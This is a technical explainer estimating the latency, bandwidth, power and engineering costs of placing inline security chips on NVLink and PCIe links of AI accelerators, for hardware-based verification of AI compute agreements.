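# Latency, bandwidth and power costs of inline security devices on NVLink and PCIe

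## What is an inline security device, and which links would it control?

An inline security device is a chip placed in the middle of a data link so that all traffic passes through it. Firewalls do something similar on office networks. In AI governance, the term refers to a proposed chip on the links of an accelerator, a chip built for AI computation such as an Nvidia GPU. The device could inspect, encrypt or block data entering and leaving the accelerator, all of which are called "gating". Accelerator links now carry terabytes per second. It is an open question whether a separate chip can gate that traffic at line rate, the link's full speed, and how much it would reduce bandwidth and increase delay, power use and breakdowns.

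### Why a separate device

The idea of an inline security device comes from work on how states could check each other's promises about AI. Training a frontier model takes many accelerators, which few companies can make, so the hardware is a natural place to look for evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, categorized the policies in eight proposals for international agreements. Five of the eight would restrict the bandwidth or latency of chips, and four call for both on-chip and off-chip verification mechanisms.

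Inspectors could do part of this work, but states are reluctant to let a rival's inspectors read their model code. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using hardware as the trusted third party. In this scheme, called flexHEG, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the accelerator and a "guarantee processor", a small general-purpose computer that sits between the accelerator and everything outside the enclosure. The processor could sign a statement that training a model took less than a given amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. It could encrypt model weights so that only approved devices can read them. It could also stop the accelerator from running a forbidden job, if its owners or a group of states configured it to do so.

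Using the security features already built into accelerators would be cheaper, but they are harder to trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says on-chip features offer the greatest transparency into what a chip is doing, but also lists unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including untrusted suppliers. Outsiders cannot audit a GPU because its design is enormous and proprietary, whereas a guarantee processor can be small and simple, and its makers can publish the design without revealing anyone's trade secrets.

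The guarantee processor still needs accurate data. If it only monitors the accelerator through a side connection, an attacker can feed it false readings. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* suggested an "accelerator interlock", which would require program instructions to pass through the compliance processor before the accelerator could load them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) extended the idea from instructions to data. It defines the interlock as any flexHEG component on the accelerator's main data path, and in the full design all data entering the accelerator must pass through it. Including data matters a good deal for overhead, because accelerators exchange far more data during training than they load as instructions.

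Two arguments favour the wider version. First, the flow of data between accelerators shows how the parts of a computation fit together, while a single accelerator in a large training run mostly multiplies matrices and looks much the same whatever the run is for. Second, the interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, so its designers could adapt it to a new model fairly quickly without knowing much about the chip. Petrie and Aarne concede that a component on the main data path has to meet higher performance requirements than a passive sensor, and may need an upgrade whenever the links get faster. They say the interlock could be a block on the accelerator die, a chiplet beside it, part of the memory, or a separate relay or switch. For a retrofit, they call a modified or replaced network card a promising option.

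A newer design avoids accelerator links. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a "Secure Gateway Device" on the connections between a data centre and the outside world. It rewrites packet headers to remove hidden messages and records a cryptographic fingerprint of the contents. It must also add little delay, but it handles much lower speeds. The design assumes that a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, or 12.5 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The newest NVLink connections of a single GPU carry 144 times as much in each direction, calculated from Nvidia's figures. The gateway also gives weaker control, because it makes the results of a secret computation hard to smuggle out but does not directly stop the computation.

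Neither design has a long engineering record. According to the 2024 memo, a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes of such chips by the end of 2025. In April 2026, the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still cited an assessment that on-chip mechanisms were at "low technological readiness", with no functional prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype, but it measures power consumption and does not sit in a data link.

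### How much burden would be acceptable

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals for flexHEG, nine of which concern the burden on AI developers. Four of those nine apply directly to a device in the data path. The device should have little effect on the interconnect's latency and throughput, at least for relevant workloads, and should draw little extra power. It should also rarely raise false alarms and not make the hardware much less reliable.

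None of the four is quantified. The only figures are a footnote's rough guess that a cost increase would be a significant burden at 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if developers need the device to satisfy regulations, and 20% if there is high-level support. To compare these increases with a slowdown, suppose that the cost of a training run is proportional to the hours its accelerators spend on it. A device that reduces training speed by a fraction *s* then multiplies the cost by 1/(1 − *s*). A 5% slowdown raises the cost by 5.3%, slightly over the regulatory allowance, and a slowdown of about 17% uses up the 20% allowance. The device's purchase price, electricity and breakdowns count towards the same allowance, so in the typical case the slowdown should stay well below 2%.

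False alarms are a serious problem because modern clusters are so large. If a cluster had 10,000 accelerators, each with one device that raised one false alarm a year, it would have about 27 false alarms a day. In a job where all the accelerators must keep in step, each false alarm could delay all of them.

### The links of an accelerator

An accelerator connects to the rest of the machine mainly through two kinds of link. PCIe is the industry-standard link to the host processor, storage and the network card, which carries traffic to other racks. NVLink is Nvidia's proprietary link between GPUs and is many times faster. A switch chip called NVSwitch joins the NVLink connections of many GPUs, so each GPU can reach any other at full speed. In Nvidia's current rack-scale machines, 72 GPUs share one NVLink network.

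The accelerator also moves data over paths other than PCIe and the GPU-to-GPU links. Its own memory is faster than any of its external links, and Nvidia specifies up to 22 terabytes per second (TB/s) for its newest GPU, Rubin. The flexHEG enclosure would contain the memory, so an interlock on the external links would not need to cover that traffic. NVLink-C2C is a harder case. This chip-to-chip link connects Nvidia's own host processors to its GPUs at 1.8 TB/s in the newest generation, counting both directions. On a machine that uses it, a device that covered only PCIe and the GPU-to-GPU links would leave this high-bandwidth path uncontrolled, unless the enclosure also contained the host processor.

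A lane is one path for bits in each direction. A link bundles several lanes, and an "x16" link has sixteen. A circuit at each end of a lane, called a SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser), converts the chip's parallel data into a fast serial signal and back. A separate chip in the middle of a link needs SerDes on both sides because it exchanges data with the chips at both ends.

Electrical signals fade and blur as they cross a circuit board, so manufacturers already sell a chip called a retimer, which sits in the middle of a link, recovers the data and transmits a fresh copy with a clean clock (Lender and Morrison, *Retimers to the Rescue*). It is the closest existing product to an inline security device. According to the *FAQs* of Astera Labs, which makes retimers, a retimer is much faster than a packet switch because it handles only the physical layer, the signals themselves, while a switch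 also has the layers that manage the link and interpret packets. A device that has to judge packets needs at least some of the logic that a retimer leaves out, so retimer delays are best treated as a lower bound on the delay a separate inspecting chip would add.

PCIe's sixth generation, Gen6, uses four voltage levels where earlier generations used two, so each lane carries two bits at a time instead of one (Das Sharma, 2022, *PCIe® 6.0 Specification and Beyond*). This doubles the data rate without a faster signal. Recent NVLink generations also use four-level signalling. With four levels, the gaps between them are smaller, so noise more easily turns one level into another.

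Gen6 therefore sends extra bits that let the receiver repair some errors itself, a technique called forward error correction (FEC). A separate check code catches errors that FEC misses, and the sender then retransmits the damaged data, which is called a replay. The designers deliberately kept the FEC light to limit delay. Ordinary networks accept about 100 nanoseconds of delay for stronger correction, but Das Sharma states in his slides that PCIe cannot tolerate that much and sets a limit of 10 nanoseconds for the sender and receiver together. Anyone proposing to add a chip to such a link is therefore dealing with engineers who count delay in single nanoseconds.

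Forward error correction (FEC) works on blocks of fixed size, so Gen6 packs everything into 256-byte flits. Each flit has 236 bytes for packets, 6 for managing the link, 8 for the check code and 6 for FEC. On a x16 link, a device running at line rate receives a new flit every 2 nanoseconds in each direction.

The last term is flow-control credits, which a receiver issues to the sender as space in its limited buffer becomes free. A sender without credits has to wait. Any device that lengthens the round trip delays the return of credits, so a link with too little buffer space can lose bandwidth even though every part of it runs at full speed.

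### How fast the links are

Makers tend to advertise link speeds as the sum of both directions. Nvidia lists NVLink 6 at 3.6 TB/s bidirectional per GPU, or 1.8 TB/s each way. Similarly, the PCIe standards body announced "up to 256 GB/s" for a x16 PCIe 6.0 link, or 128 GB/s each way (announcement carried by insideHPC, *PCI-SIG Releases PCIe 6.0 Specification*, 2022).

| Link | Each direction (GB/s) | Both directions (GB/s) | Where Nvidia uses it |
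|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe Gen5 x16 | 64 | 128 | Hopper GPUs, Grace host processor |
| PCIe Gen6 x16 | 128 | 256 | Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, Vera host processor |
| NVLink 4 | 450 | 900 | Hopper GPUs, 18 links each |
| NVLink 5 | 900 | 1,800 | Blackwell GPUs, 18 links each |
| NVLink 6 | 1,800 | 3,600 | Rubin GPUs, 36 links each |

The NVLink totals are Nvidia's specifications, and the figures for each direction are half those totals. The PCIe figures follow from the specified rate per lane. All are raw speeds, before protocol overhead. *PCIe Gen6* calculates that flit overhead leaves about 118 of the 128 GB/s for packets.

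The per-direction column is the one to use for transfer times. Sending a gigabyte from one Hopper GPU to another over NVLink takes at least 2.2 milliseconds at 450 GB/s. Dividing by the advertised 900 GB/s, which counts both directions, gives half the true time. An inline device's power and circuitry depend on the total instead, because the device has to process traffic in both directions.

NVLink 5 and NVLink 6 are both current. Nvidia says that cloud companies are deploying its Blackwell-based GB300 racks, which use NVLink 5, at scale. Their successor, Vera Rubin, is a 72-GPU rack that combines Rubin GPUs with Vera host processors and uses NVLink 6. By the start of December 2026, Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, according to its vice-president Ian Buck, as reported by 박 (2026) in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. A thousand racks contain 72,000 GPUs and,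 at 36 links per GPU, about 2.6 million NVLink connections. An interlock would have to cover all of them, because traffic could bypass it through any unguarded link. It is disputed whether anyone but Nvidia could put a chip in these links.

### Three jobs and four costs

Inspecting, encrypting and blocking traffic place different demands on the hardware. A device that only inspects traffic can read it from a buffer while the data continues to its destination. Petrie and Aarne consider this kind of interlock easier to build and scale up.

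Encryption has to process every byte, and the usual cipher for fast links is AES-GCM, which hides the data and adds a tag that reveals tampering. Hiding the data need not add much delay, because the hardware can prepare the secret pattern in advance and combine it with the data on arrival. The amount of work is still considerable, and Petrie and Aarne estimate it at roughly 3% of an H100's computing power for all of its NVLink traffic. Switches that do arithmetic on the data passing through them, as Nvidia's do, would also need the encryption keys, so Petrie and Aarne would make the switches flexHEG devices as well.

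The overhead of blocking depends on when the device decides what to block. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, the guarantee processors exchange keys before a job starts, and an accelerator that lacks approval never receives the key it would need to read its neighbours' data. This decision happens once per cluster, and afterwards the only overhead is encryption. A device that has to approve each packet based on its contents must hold the packet until the check is complete, which delays all traffic, including the packets it approves.

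A device doing any of these jobs can add delay, reduce bandwidth, draw power and introduce faults. The delay is the extra time data takes to reach its destination. Bandwidth falls if the device cannot keep up with the line rate, or if tags and other additions take up room on the link. Power is the energy per bit multiplied by the bits per second. At NVLink 6 speeds, each picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per bit adds about 29 watts per GPU. Faults include damaged data, dropped links and false alarms, any of which can stall a training run that depends on thousands of accelerators at once.

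## What does it take to process every byte at full link speed?

A device that gates a link must receive every bit on one side and send it out on the other as fast as the bits arrive. Chips already on the market do something close to this for PCIe. An NVLink device would need between half as many and just as many high-speed lanes as one of Nvidia's switch chips, plus dozens of cipher engines running in parallel. If it analysed the traffic's content, it would also need memory as fast as a GPU's.

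### Two sets of lanes

Like a retimer, an inline device terminates every lane that reaches it and starts a new one on the other side. It therefore needs twice as many lanes as the link it protects, half facing the accelerator and half facing the rest of the machine.

Each of a Blackwell GPU's 18 NVLink 5 links carries 50 GB/s each way, over two lanes of 200 gigabits per second (Gb/s) in each direction. The GPU thus has 36 full-duplex lanes, which send and receive at the same time, and the device needs 72, with 36 on each side. NVIDIA's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion*, a slide deck from August 2025, lists 72 ports on the NVLink 5 Switch chip, or 144 lanes, twice as many as a device for one GPU would have. A GB300 rack contains 18 switch chips, and devices for its 72 GPUs would need as many lanes as 36 more switch chips.

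An NVLink 5 lane has one pair of wires for sending and another for receiving, but an NVLink 6 lane sends in both directions over the same pair at once (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*). The two signals add up on the wires, so each end recovers the incoming signal by subtracting a copy of what it is sending, a technique called echo cancellation. Each link has two such lanes, so the 36 links of a Rubin GPU make 72 full-duplex lanes on 72 pairs of wires, the same number of pairs as on Blackwell. An inline device needs 144 lanes, as many as an NVLink 6 Switch chip has.

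Those lanes are also harder to build. Chu and colleagues note that chips had previously used this signalling over less than 5 millimetres, while Nvidia runs it over at least a metre of copper. If the subtracted copy is even slightly late, the link can fail. The inline device would need the same circuit on both sides. An off-the-shelf SerDes with separate wires for sending and receiving could not connect to these lanes.

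At the end of October, Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that Nvidia had lowered the speed of NVLink 6 from the announced 3.6 TB/s per GPU to 3 TB/s, or 1.5 TB/s each way. It also cut the Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s. If all 72 lanes remain in use, each now carries about 167 Gb/s instead of 200. The device still needs 144 lanes, because it has to cover every lane that could carry traffic.

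Prototype builders would normally start with an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can configure after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne also favor FPGAs for security reasons, because outsiders can audit the configuration and the chip's uniform structure may make hidden changes easier to spot. But FPGAs lack the transceivers to handle NVLink at full speed. AMD's Versal Premium, one of the largest FPGA families, offers up to 70 transceivers at 112 Gb/s, two short of the 72 lanes of 100 Gb/s needed for a Hopper GPU with NVLink 4. NVLink 5 uses 200 Gb/s signals, which a 112 Gb/s transceiver cannot receive.

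Processing every byte at full link speed is much easier on PCIe than on NVLink. An inline device on a x16 link needs 32 lanes, and Nvidia's current network card chip, ConnectX-9, already contains a 48-lane PCIe Gen6 switch, according to Chu and colleagues.

So an NVLink device would have to be a custom chip. Suitable SerDes designs for separate wire pairs can be licensed. Synopsys, a chip-design supplier, offers one that runs at up to 224 Gb/s, along with controllers for UALink, an open standard for links between accelerators. The protocol is the bigger obstacle, because NVLink is proprietary. Nvidia's slides describe an "NVLink chiplet" that contains the protocol and the SerDes, to which partner companies attach their own processors through a standard interface. Anyone else building an inline device would need similar access to the protocol.

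### Why the work has to be parallel

Once the bits are inside the device, ordinary digital logic processes them. This logic typically runs at around 1 GHz, or one step per nanosecond, so a link's speed in GB/s is also the number of bytes that arrive in each step. The table applies this to a device on each link, using the makers' specified speeds.

| Link | Lanes on the accelerator | Lanes on the device | Bytes per cycle, each direction | AES engines, each direction |
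|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe Gen5 x16 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 4 |
| PCIe Gen6 x16 | 16 | 32 | 128 | 8 |
| NVLink 4 | 36 | 72 | 450 | 29 |
| NVLink 5 | 36 | 72 | 900 | 57 |
| NVLink 6 | 72 | 144 | 1,500 | 94 |

The last column assumes a common design, a pipelined AES engine. AES works on 16-byte blocks, and with a 256-bit key it puts each block through 14 rounds of scrambling. The engine has a separate circuit for every round, so 14 blocks are in progress at any time and one finishes in each cycle. At 1 GHz this gives 16 GB/s. A single engine would have to run at 56 GHz to encrypt NVLink 5 traffic, roughly ten times the clock speed of the fastest processors. At the speed Nvidia originally announced, NVLink 6 would have needed 113 engines in each direction.

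The device encrypts what leaves the accelerator and decrypts what arrives, which doubles the totals to 114 engines for NVLink 5 and 188 for NVLink 6. The totals double again if the accelerator already encrypts its own links and the device has to read the contents. The device must then hold the accelerator's keys and decrypt, inspect and re-encrypt each packet.

Giving each link its own engines wastes some capacity. One NVLink 5 link delivers 50 bytes per cycle in each direction, slightly more than three blocks, so it needs four engines per direction. The GPU's 18 links then need 72 engines per direction, instead of 57 if they shared them. A designer could avoid this by raising the clock about 4%, which would make three engines per link enough.

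Software on a small processor could not encrypt every byte at full link speed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AES-GCM takes about 75 simple operations per byte, 50 for the cipher and 25 for the authentication tag. For NVLink 6 in both directions, that comes to 225 trillion operations per second. The guarantee processor can choose the keys, but the encryption needs dedicated circuits.

Chip designers can already license such circuits. *Securing UALink* (Neustadter and van der Leest, 2026) describes a Synopsys security module that performs AES-GCM on lanes of up to 200 Gb/s and can be divided into as many as four ports. If one module serves four lanes, nine modules would match the lane count of an NVLink 5 GPU, and 18 would match that of an NVLink 6 GPU. Synopsys advertises low delay, area and power but gives no figures. The module sits inside the accelerator, next to link circuits that the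 chip needs anyway, while a separate inline chip has to add all of its lanes.

### How AES-GCM divides the work

AES-GCM suits this kind of hardware because the engines hardly depend on each other. The cipher never scrambles the data directly. It scrambles a counter and combines the result with the data:

C_i = P_i ⊕ AES_K(N, i)

Here P_i is the i-th block of data, C_i the encrypted block, K the key and N the nonce, a number that changes with every message. ⊕ (XOR) compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. No block depends on the one before it, so 57 engines can encrypt 57 consecutive blocks at once. The receiver produces the same scrambled counters and applies ⊕ to them and the encrypted blocks, which restores the data.

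The tag looks less promising at first. It comes from a running calculation in which each step needs the previous result:

X_i = (X_{i−1} ⊕ C_i) · H

H is a secret value derived from the key, and the dot is a special multiplication of 128-bit numbers. Written out for four blocks, however, the calculation becomes

X_4 = C_1·H⁴ ⊕ C_2·H³ ⊕ C_3·H² ⊕ C_4·H

A device that has stored the powers of H can do all four multiplications at once and combine the results. The last step mixes in the message length and one more encrypted counter. Designers can also size the cipher and tag circuits independently. Neustadter (2022) reports in *Protecting Data over PCIe & CXL in Cloud Computing* that Synopsys's PCIe module lets them configure the widths of both circuits to save either area or delay.

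The weak point is the nonce, which a device must never reuse with the same key. If it does, both messages get the same scrambled counters. An eavesdropper can then apply ⊕ to the two encrypted messages, which cancels the counters and leaves the difference between the original messages. Anyone who knows or guesses one original can read the other. The two tags also yield an equation in which H is the only unknown, and an attacker who learns H can forge tags on false messages. Petrie and Aarne warn that a single reuse could allow attackers to infer the secret key, though strictly this applies to H and not to the AES key.

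Avoiding nonce reuse takes some planning at NVLink speeds. If each packet carries 256 bytes of data and a 16-byte header, and gets its own nonce, NVLink 5 uses 3.3 billion nonces per second in each direction. NIST, the US standards institute, allows about 4.3 billion randomly chosen nonces per key, which the link would use up in 1.3 seconds. A 64-bit counter would last more than 170 years. *How PCIe's TDISP Architecture Improves Interface Security* (Neustadter and Solomon, 2023) gives an hour or ten minutes as examples of how long a key might stay in use. In ten minutes, the link would send about 2 trillion packets, well within the counter's range.

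Counters can still lead to nonce reuse. If many engines share a key, two of them might use the same count, so part of the nonce should identify the link. If the counters restart from zero after a power cut, the device must discard the old key. When a link resends a damaged packet, it must resend the same encrypted bits, because encrypting changed data under the old nonce would give an eavesdropper the pair of messages described above.

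In Petrie and Aarne's design, each accelerator encrypts everything it sends with one key, which it shares with all approved receivers. This suits the way AI jobs communicate, because an NVLink switch can copy one encrypted packet to many GPUs and all of them can read it. With a separate key for each pair of GPUs, the sender would have to encrypt the same data up to 71 times in a 72-GPU rack. But an attacker who breaks into one device obtains the keys of every accelerator that sends data to it, and can read their traffic or impersonate them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders could occasionally sign a summary of their past traffic with a private key that never leaves the device, which would expose impostors.

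The receiving side needs memory to hold each sender's key, because packets from different senders arrive interleaved. AES-256 expands each key into 240 bytes of round keys. For 71 senders that is 17 KB, or just under 1 MB if each of the 57 receiving engines keeps its own copy.

Switches that add up data in transit must decrypt and re-encrypt it. One NVLink 5 Switch chip would need 225 cipher engines in each direction to do this for all its traffic. The 18 switch chips in a rack would need 8,100 engines in total, about as many as the security devices on all 72 GPUs.

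### How much bandwidth do the tags use?

Encrypted data is as long as the original, so encryption alone uses no extra bandwidth, but the authentication tags do. Under IDE, the PCIe standard's own encryption, each protected packet carries a 4-byte marker, and a 12-byte tag covers either one packet or a group of up to eight. Each end of the link keeps its own packet count, so the nonce does not have to be sent with the data.

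The share of the link that markers and tags take up depends mainly on packet size. The table shows this share, calculated for packets with a 16-byte header and excluding other link overhead.

| Data in the packet | One tag per packet | One tag per eight packets |
|---|---|---|
| None (a read request) | 50% | 26% |
| 64 bytes | 17% | 6% |
| 256 bytes | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| 4,096 bytes | 0.4% | 0.1% |

PCIe packets can carry up to 4,096 bytes of data, but many machines use 256 or 512. Nvidia does not publish the packet format of current NVLink generations. If NVLink packets resembled those in the 256-byte row and each had its own tag, tags and markers would take 50 GB/s of NVLink 5's 900 GB/s, which is the capacity of one of its 18 links. On NVLink 6 they would take 83 GB/s, more than a PCIe Gen5 x16 link carries.

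Grouping cuts this loss by more than half, but the receiver can only check a tag once the last packet of the group arrives. Until then it must either hold the earlier packets or pass on data that someone may have altered. CXL, a memory-sharing link built on PCIe, offers both options as modes of its IDE. Holding the packets is the only safe option for a device meant to block forbidden traffic.

UALink's security layer allows a third choice, which is to encrypt without tags. Neustadter and van der Leest say that it requires encryption but makes authentication, the job of the tag, optional. Leaving out the tags saves all the bandwidth they would use, and eavesdroppers still learn nothing. But because of the way ⊕ works, an attacker who flips a bit in the encrypted data flips the same bit in the decrypted data, and without a tag the receiver won't notice. This might be acceptable if the only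 goal is to keep model weights secret, but a guarantee processor that relies on messages from other guarantee processors needs the tags.

Tags also create a problem specific to inline devices, because they lengthen the data but the outgoing lanes are no faster than the incoming ones. When the accelerator sends at full speed, the device has to slow it down to make room for the tags. The device also cannot encrypt everything, because a switch must be able to read where a packet is going. The PCIe 6.0 version of IDE therefore encrypts only part of the header.

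### How deep should inspection go?

Encryption processes all data the same way, but the processing required for inspection depends on what the device looks for. With 256 bytes of data per packet, NVLink 5 delivers 3.3 packets per cycle in each direction and NVLink 6 delivers 5.5. With 64 bytes per packet, NVLink 5 delivers 11.

Filtering by header is the least demanding kind of inspection. The device checks a few fields, such as the destination and the type of request, against a list of rules. In a 72-GPU rack, a list of permitted destinations needs only 72 bits. Each NVLink 5 link can have its own copy of the list and its own comparison circuit, since even small packets arrive on a single link less than once per cycle. PCIe chips already do similar checks. Neustadter and Solomon describe Synopsys controllers for TDISP, a PCIe protocol that protects traffic between a virtual machine and a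 device. The controllers handle a bit on every packet that marks protected traffic and apply rule checks to incoming requests. A header filter can keep an accelerator out of an unapproved cluster, but it cannot identify what approved accelerators send each other.

Logging destinations and volumes adds little overhead if the device keeps only totals. One counter for packets and one for bytes, for each of 72 partners and both directions, takes 2.3 KB. Saving these totals every millisecond produces 2.3 MB/s, or about 200 GB per day for each GPU. That is enough to reveal which accelerators work together and the timing pattern of their traffic. Logging every packet would produce 53 GB/s, or 4.6 petabytes per GPU per day, even at only 8 bytes per entry.

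A device can also hash the payload. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of data, and nobody can feasibly find other data that matches it. The developer can later show the original data to an auditor, who recomputes the hash to confirm that the link carried that data. SHA-256, a common hash, puts each 64-byte block through 64 rounds, so a circuit that performs one round per cycle handles one byte per cycle. At 1 GHz, NVLink 5 would need 900 such circuits in each direction, compared with roughly 800 circuits for the AES rounds. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed for the edge of a data centre also hashes traffic, but its 12.5 GB/s link would need only 13 circuits.

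Anyone who knows the key can construct different data with the same AES-GCM tag, so logging these tags instead of hashes would prove little to an outsider, even though the device already calculates them. But a 32-byte hash for every 256-byte packet would produce more than 100 GB/s of hashes in each direction, which is too much to store. The device would have to combine the hashes, for example into one per millisecond. Since NVLink traffic spreads over many links, it would also have to combine them in an order that the developer can reproduce later.

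Auditors may not need to hash the traffic at all. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which the hardware hashes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random moments. The developer later supplies the matching snapshots and the code and data that led from one to the next. A snapshot of a GPU with 288 GB of memory contains as much data as NVLink 5 can send in a third of a second.

The most demanding option is to analyse the content, for instance to work out whether the numbers passing through belong to a forbidden training run. A single packet reveals almost nothing about that, so the device would have to collect packets from all the links, reassemble the arrays they carry and compare those arrays over time. One millisecond of NVLink 5 traffic in both directions is 1.8 GB, far too much to keep on the chip. Writing every byte to external memory and reading it back once takes 3.6 TB/s for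 NVLink 5, more than the roughly 3 TB/s of an H100's memory, and 6 TB/s for NVLink 6.

Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip, which takes about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. Chu and colleagues put a GB200's GPU at 10,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, and 1/192 of that is about 52 trillion. The arithmetic unit in an NVLink 5 Switch performs 3.6 trillion, although with more precise numbers. A device that analysed all content at line rate would therefore be something like a small accelerator. A custom chip could handle the other kinds of inspection, and a device could run the most compute-intensive analysis on only a sample of the traffic.

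### Credits and buffers

Even a device that processes every byte in time can slow down the link if it delays the return of flow-control credits. For the link to stay busy, the receiver needs enough buffer space to cover all the data sent during one credit loop: the time from sending a packet to getting its credit back. If *R* is the speed of the link, *B* the size of the buffer and *T* the length of the loop, then

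actual speed = the smaller of *R* and *B* / *T*

Suppose an NVLink 5 GPU and its switches have buffers sized for a 500-nanosecond loop, which takes 450 KB in each direction at 900 GB/s. A device that only forwards bits but adds 200 nanoseconds to the loop would require another 180 KB in each direction. Without larger buffers, the link can send only 450 KB every 700 nanoseconds, or 643 GB/s, which is 71% of its full speed. The same delay would require an extra 300 KB on NVLink 6 but only 26 KB on a PCIe Gen6 x16 link.

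The 500-nanosecond figure is illustrative because Nvidia does not publish the size of NVLink's buffers. If the buffers have enough spare room, the added delay does not reduce bandwidth. But they are part of the GPU and the switch, so whoever adds the device cannot enlarge them.

PCIe also counts header and data credits separately, and traffic made up of small packets can run out of header credits first. With 64 bytes of data per packet, an extra 200 nanoseconds on Gen6 x16 would require another 320 header credits. The sender also keeps a copy of everything it has sent until the receiver confirms arrival, so a longer loop requires more space for these copies. When that space is full, the sender must stop.

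A device can avoid most of this by ending the accelerator's link and starting a new one to the switch. It issues its own credits to the accelerator and receives credits from the switch, which splits the long credit loop into two shorter ones. The time the device holds a packet then doesn't delay the accelerator's credits, as long as the device has buffer space. Holding all traffic for 100 nanoseconds to check it requires 90 KB of buffer in each direction on NVLink 5.

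Splitting the loop requires little memory. If both loops last 500 nanoseconds, an NVLink 5 device needs 450 KB on each side for arriving data and another 450 KB on each side for copies it may have to resend. The total is 1.8 MB per GPU for NVLink 5 and 3 MB for NVLink 6, compared with 162 MB of level-3 cache on Nvidia's Vera processor. Splitting the loop is harder in other respects, because the device has to implement the whole link protocol, including credits and resends. For NVLink, this again requires Nvidia's cooperation.

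Splitting the loop does not help when an accelerator is waiting for replies. A GPU reading another GPU's memory can have only a limited number of requests open at once, and each stays open until its data arrives. To sustain 900 GB/s with 200 nanoseconds of extra delay, a GPU reading 256 bytes at a time would need about 700 more open requests, which buffers in the inline device cannot provide.

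## How much delay does another chip in the link add?

A chip that only cleans up the signal adds about 10 nanoseconds. A custom chip that reads packets, applies rules to them and encrypts the data would add roughly 30 to 160 nanoseconds each way on PCIe Gen6, and perhaps 250 on NVLink. Most of this delay comes from ending one link and starting another, and little of it comes from cryptography.

### Retimers

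The chip that adds the least delay to a link is a redriver, an analog amplifier that does not recover the bits. Texas Instruments (2021) gives its delay as 100 picoseconds (0.1 nanoseconds). A similar circuit could cut the link on command, but it could not read the data passing through it. Inspection therefore requires at least a retimer, which recovers the bits and realigns lanes that have drifted apart.

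PCIe limits the delay a retimer may add. Texas Instruments gives the limit as 64 nanoseconds for PCIe 4.0, and Tallis (2020), in *Microchip Announces PCIe 5.0 And CXL Retimers*, puts it at around 50 to 60 for PCIe 5.0. By their makers' specifications, retimers add much less than this. The Gen5 retimers that Tallis describes add less than 10 nanoseconds. For Gen6, Microchip's *XpressConnect PCIe 6.0 and CXL 3.1 Retimers* (2026) advertises less than 12 nanoseconds, about 80% below the PCIe 6.0 limit, which implies a limit of about 60. Credo's *PCIe retimer solutions* lists a Gen6 retimer with a delay below 7 nanoseconds. Astera Labs' *Aries PCIe Smart Retimers* gives no delay for the first PCIe 7 retimer, which is in pre-production.

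PCIe also allows at most two retimers in a link, though not because of delay. The retimer chapter of the PCIe 6.0 specification, which CSDN's *4.3 Retimers* reproduces, gives two main reasons. First, chips with separate clocks drift slightly out of step, so each retimer inserts or removes filler symbols to compensate, and the standard limits these changes. Second, each stretch of the link has to tune its signals when the link starts up. At Gen4 speeds and above, a retimer gets 22 milliseconds for steps that an ordinary port may take 24 milliseconds to complete, and a longer chain would leave less time to spare. A note by Texas Instruments (2021) adds that more than two retimers can amplify jitter, small errors in the timing of the signal. Das Sharma (2023) lists the same maximum for PCIe 7.0.

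A PCIe link can have at most two retimers. Large servers often need retimers already, as Tallis points out, so a link might have no room for a security device that counted as one. But only some security devices could count as retimers, because the specification requires a retimer to forward all symbols unchanged, apart from filler and some control messages. A device that encrypts data, adds tags or removes packets has to act as a full PCIe port on each side, as a switch does. Each side is then a separate link with its own allowance of two retimers, so the device doesn't count toward the limit, but it adds much more delay than a retimer would.

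A device that only inspects traffic could still be a retimer. It would copy the recovered bits to a side circuit, which decodes them while the originals continue along the link. This would delay the traffic by only 7 to 12 nanoseconds, the same as a Gen6 retimer.

### Why reading packets takes longer

A Gen6 x16 link delivers 896 bytes, or three and a half flits, in 7 nanoseconds. A retimer passes the flits on without decoding them. A device that changes packets has to undo most of what the sender did to prepare the data for the wire, then redo it before sending the data on. *An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect* (2023) lists the steps for CXL, which uses the same physical signals as PCIe. Logic behind the SerDes unscrambles the data and aligns the lanes. The link layer checks for errors, manages credits and handles replays. The transaction layer then unpacks the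 flits and queues their contents.

In 2019 Broadcom turned its PCIe 4.0 switch technology into a retimer with 16 lanes on each side. Broadcom's *PCIe 4.0 Connectivity for Server, Storage, and Cloud* lists a packet delay of 105 nanoseconds, about ten times that of the Gen5 retimers. The chip uses cut-through forwarding, which starts sending a packet before the end of it has arrived, so waiting for complete packets does not explain the gap. The *PCIe switch chipset catalog* (2025) lists 115 nanoseconds for Broadcom's Gen5 switches, whether they have 48 lanes or 144. This suggests that handling the protocol takes most of the time and choosing among many ports takes little.

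Better designs can be considerably faster. *An Introduction to the Compute Express Link (CXL) Interconnect* reports that crossing a CXL link adds 57 nanoseconds to a memory access on an Intel server processor. The request passes through a port on each chip, and so does the reply, making four port crossings in total. Data passing through an inline device in one direction crosses two, so a device with equally fast ports would add about half as much delay, or 28 nanoseconds. This estimate is based on a link that Intel's engineers had optimised for low delay, and a first custom security chip is more likely to resemble the Broadcom switches.

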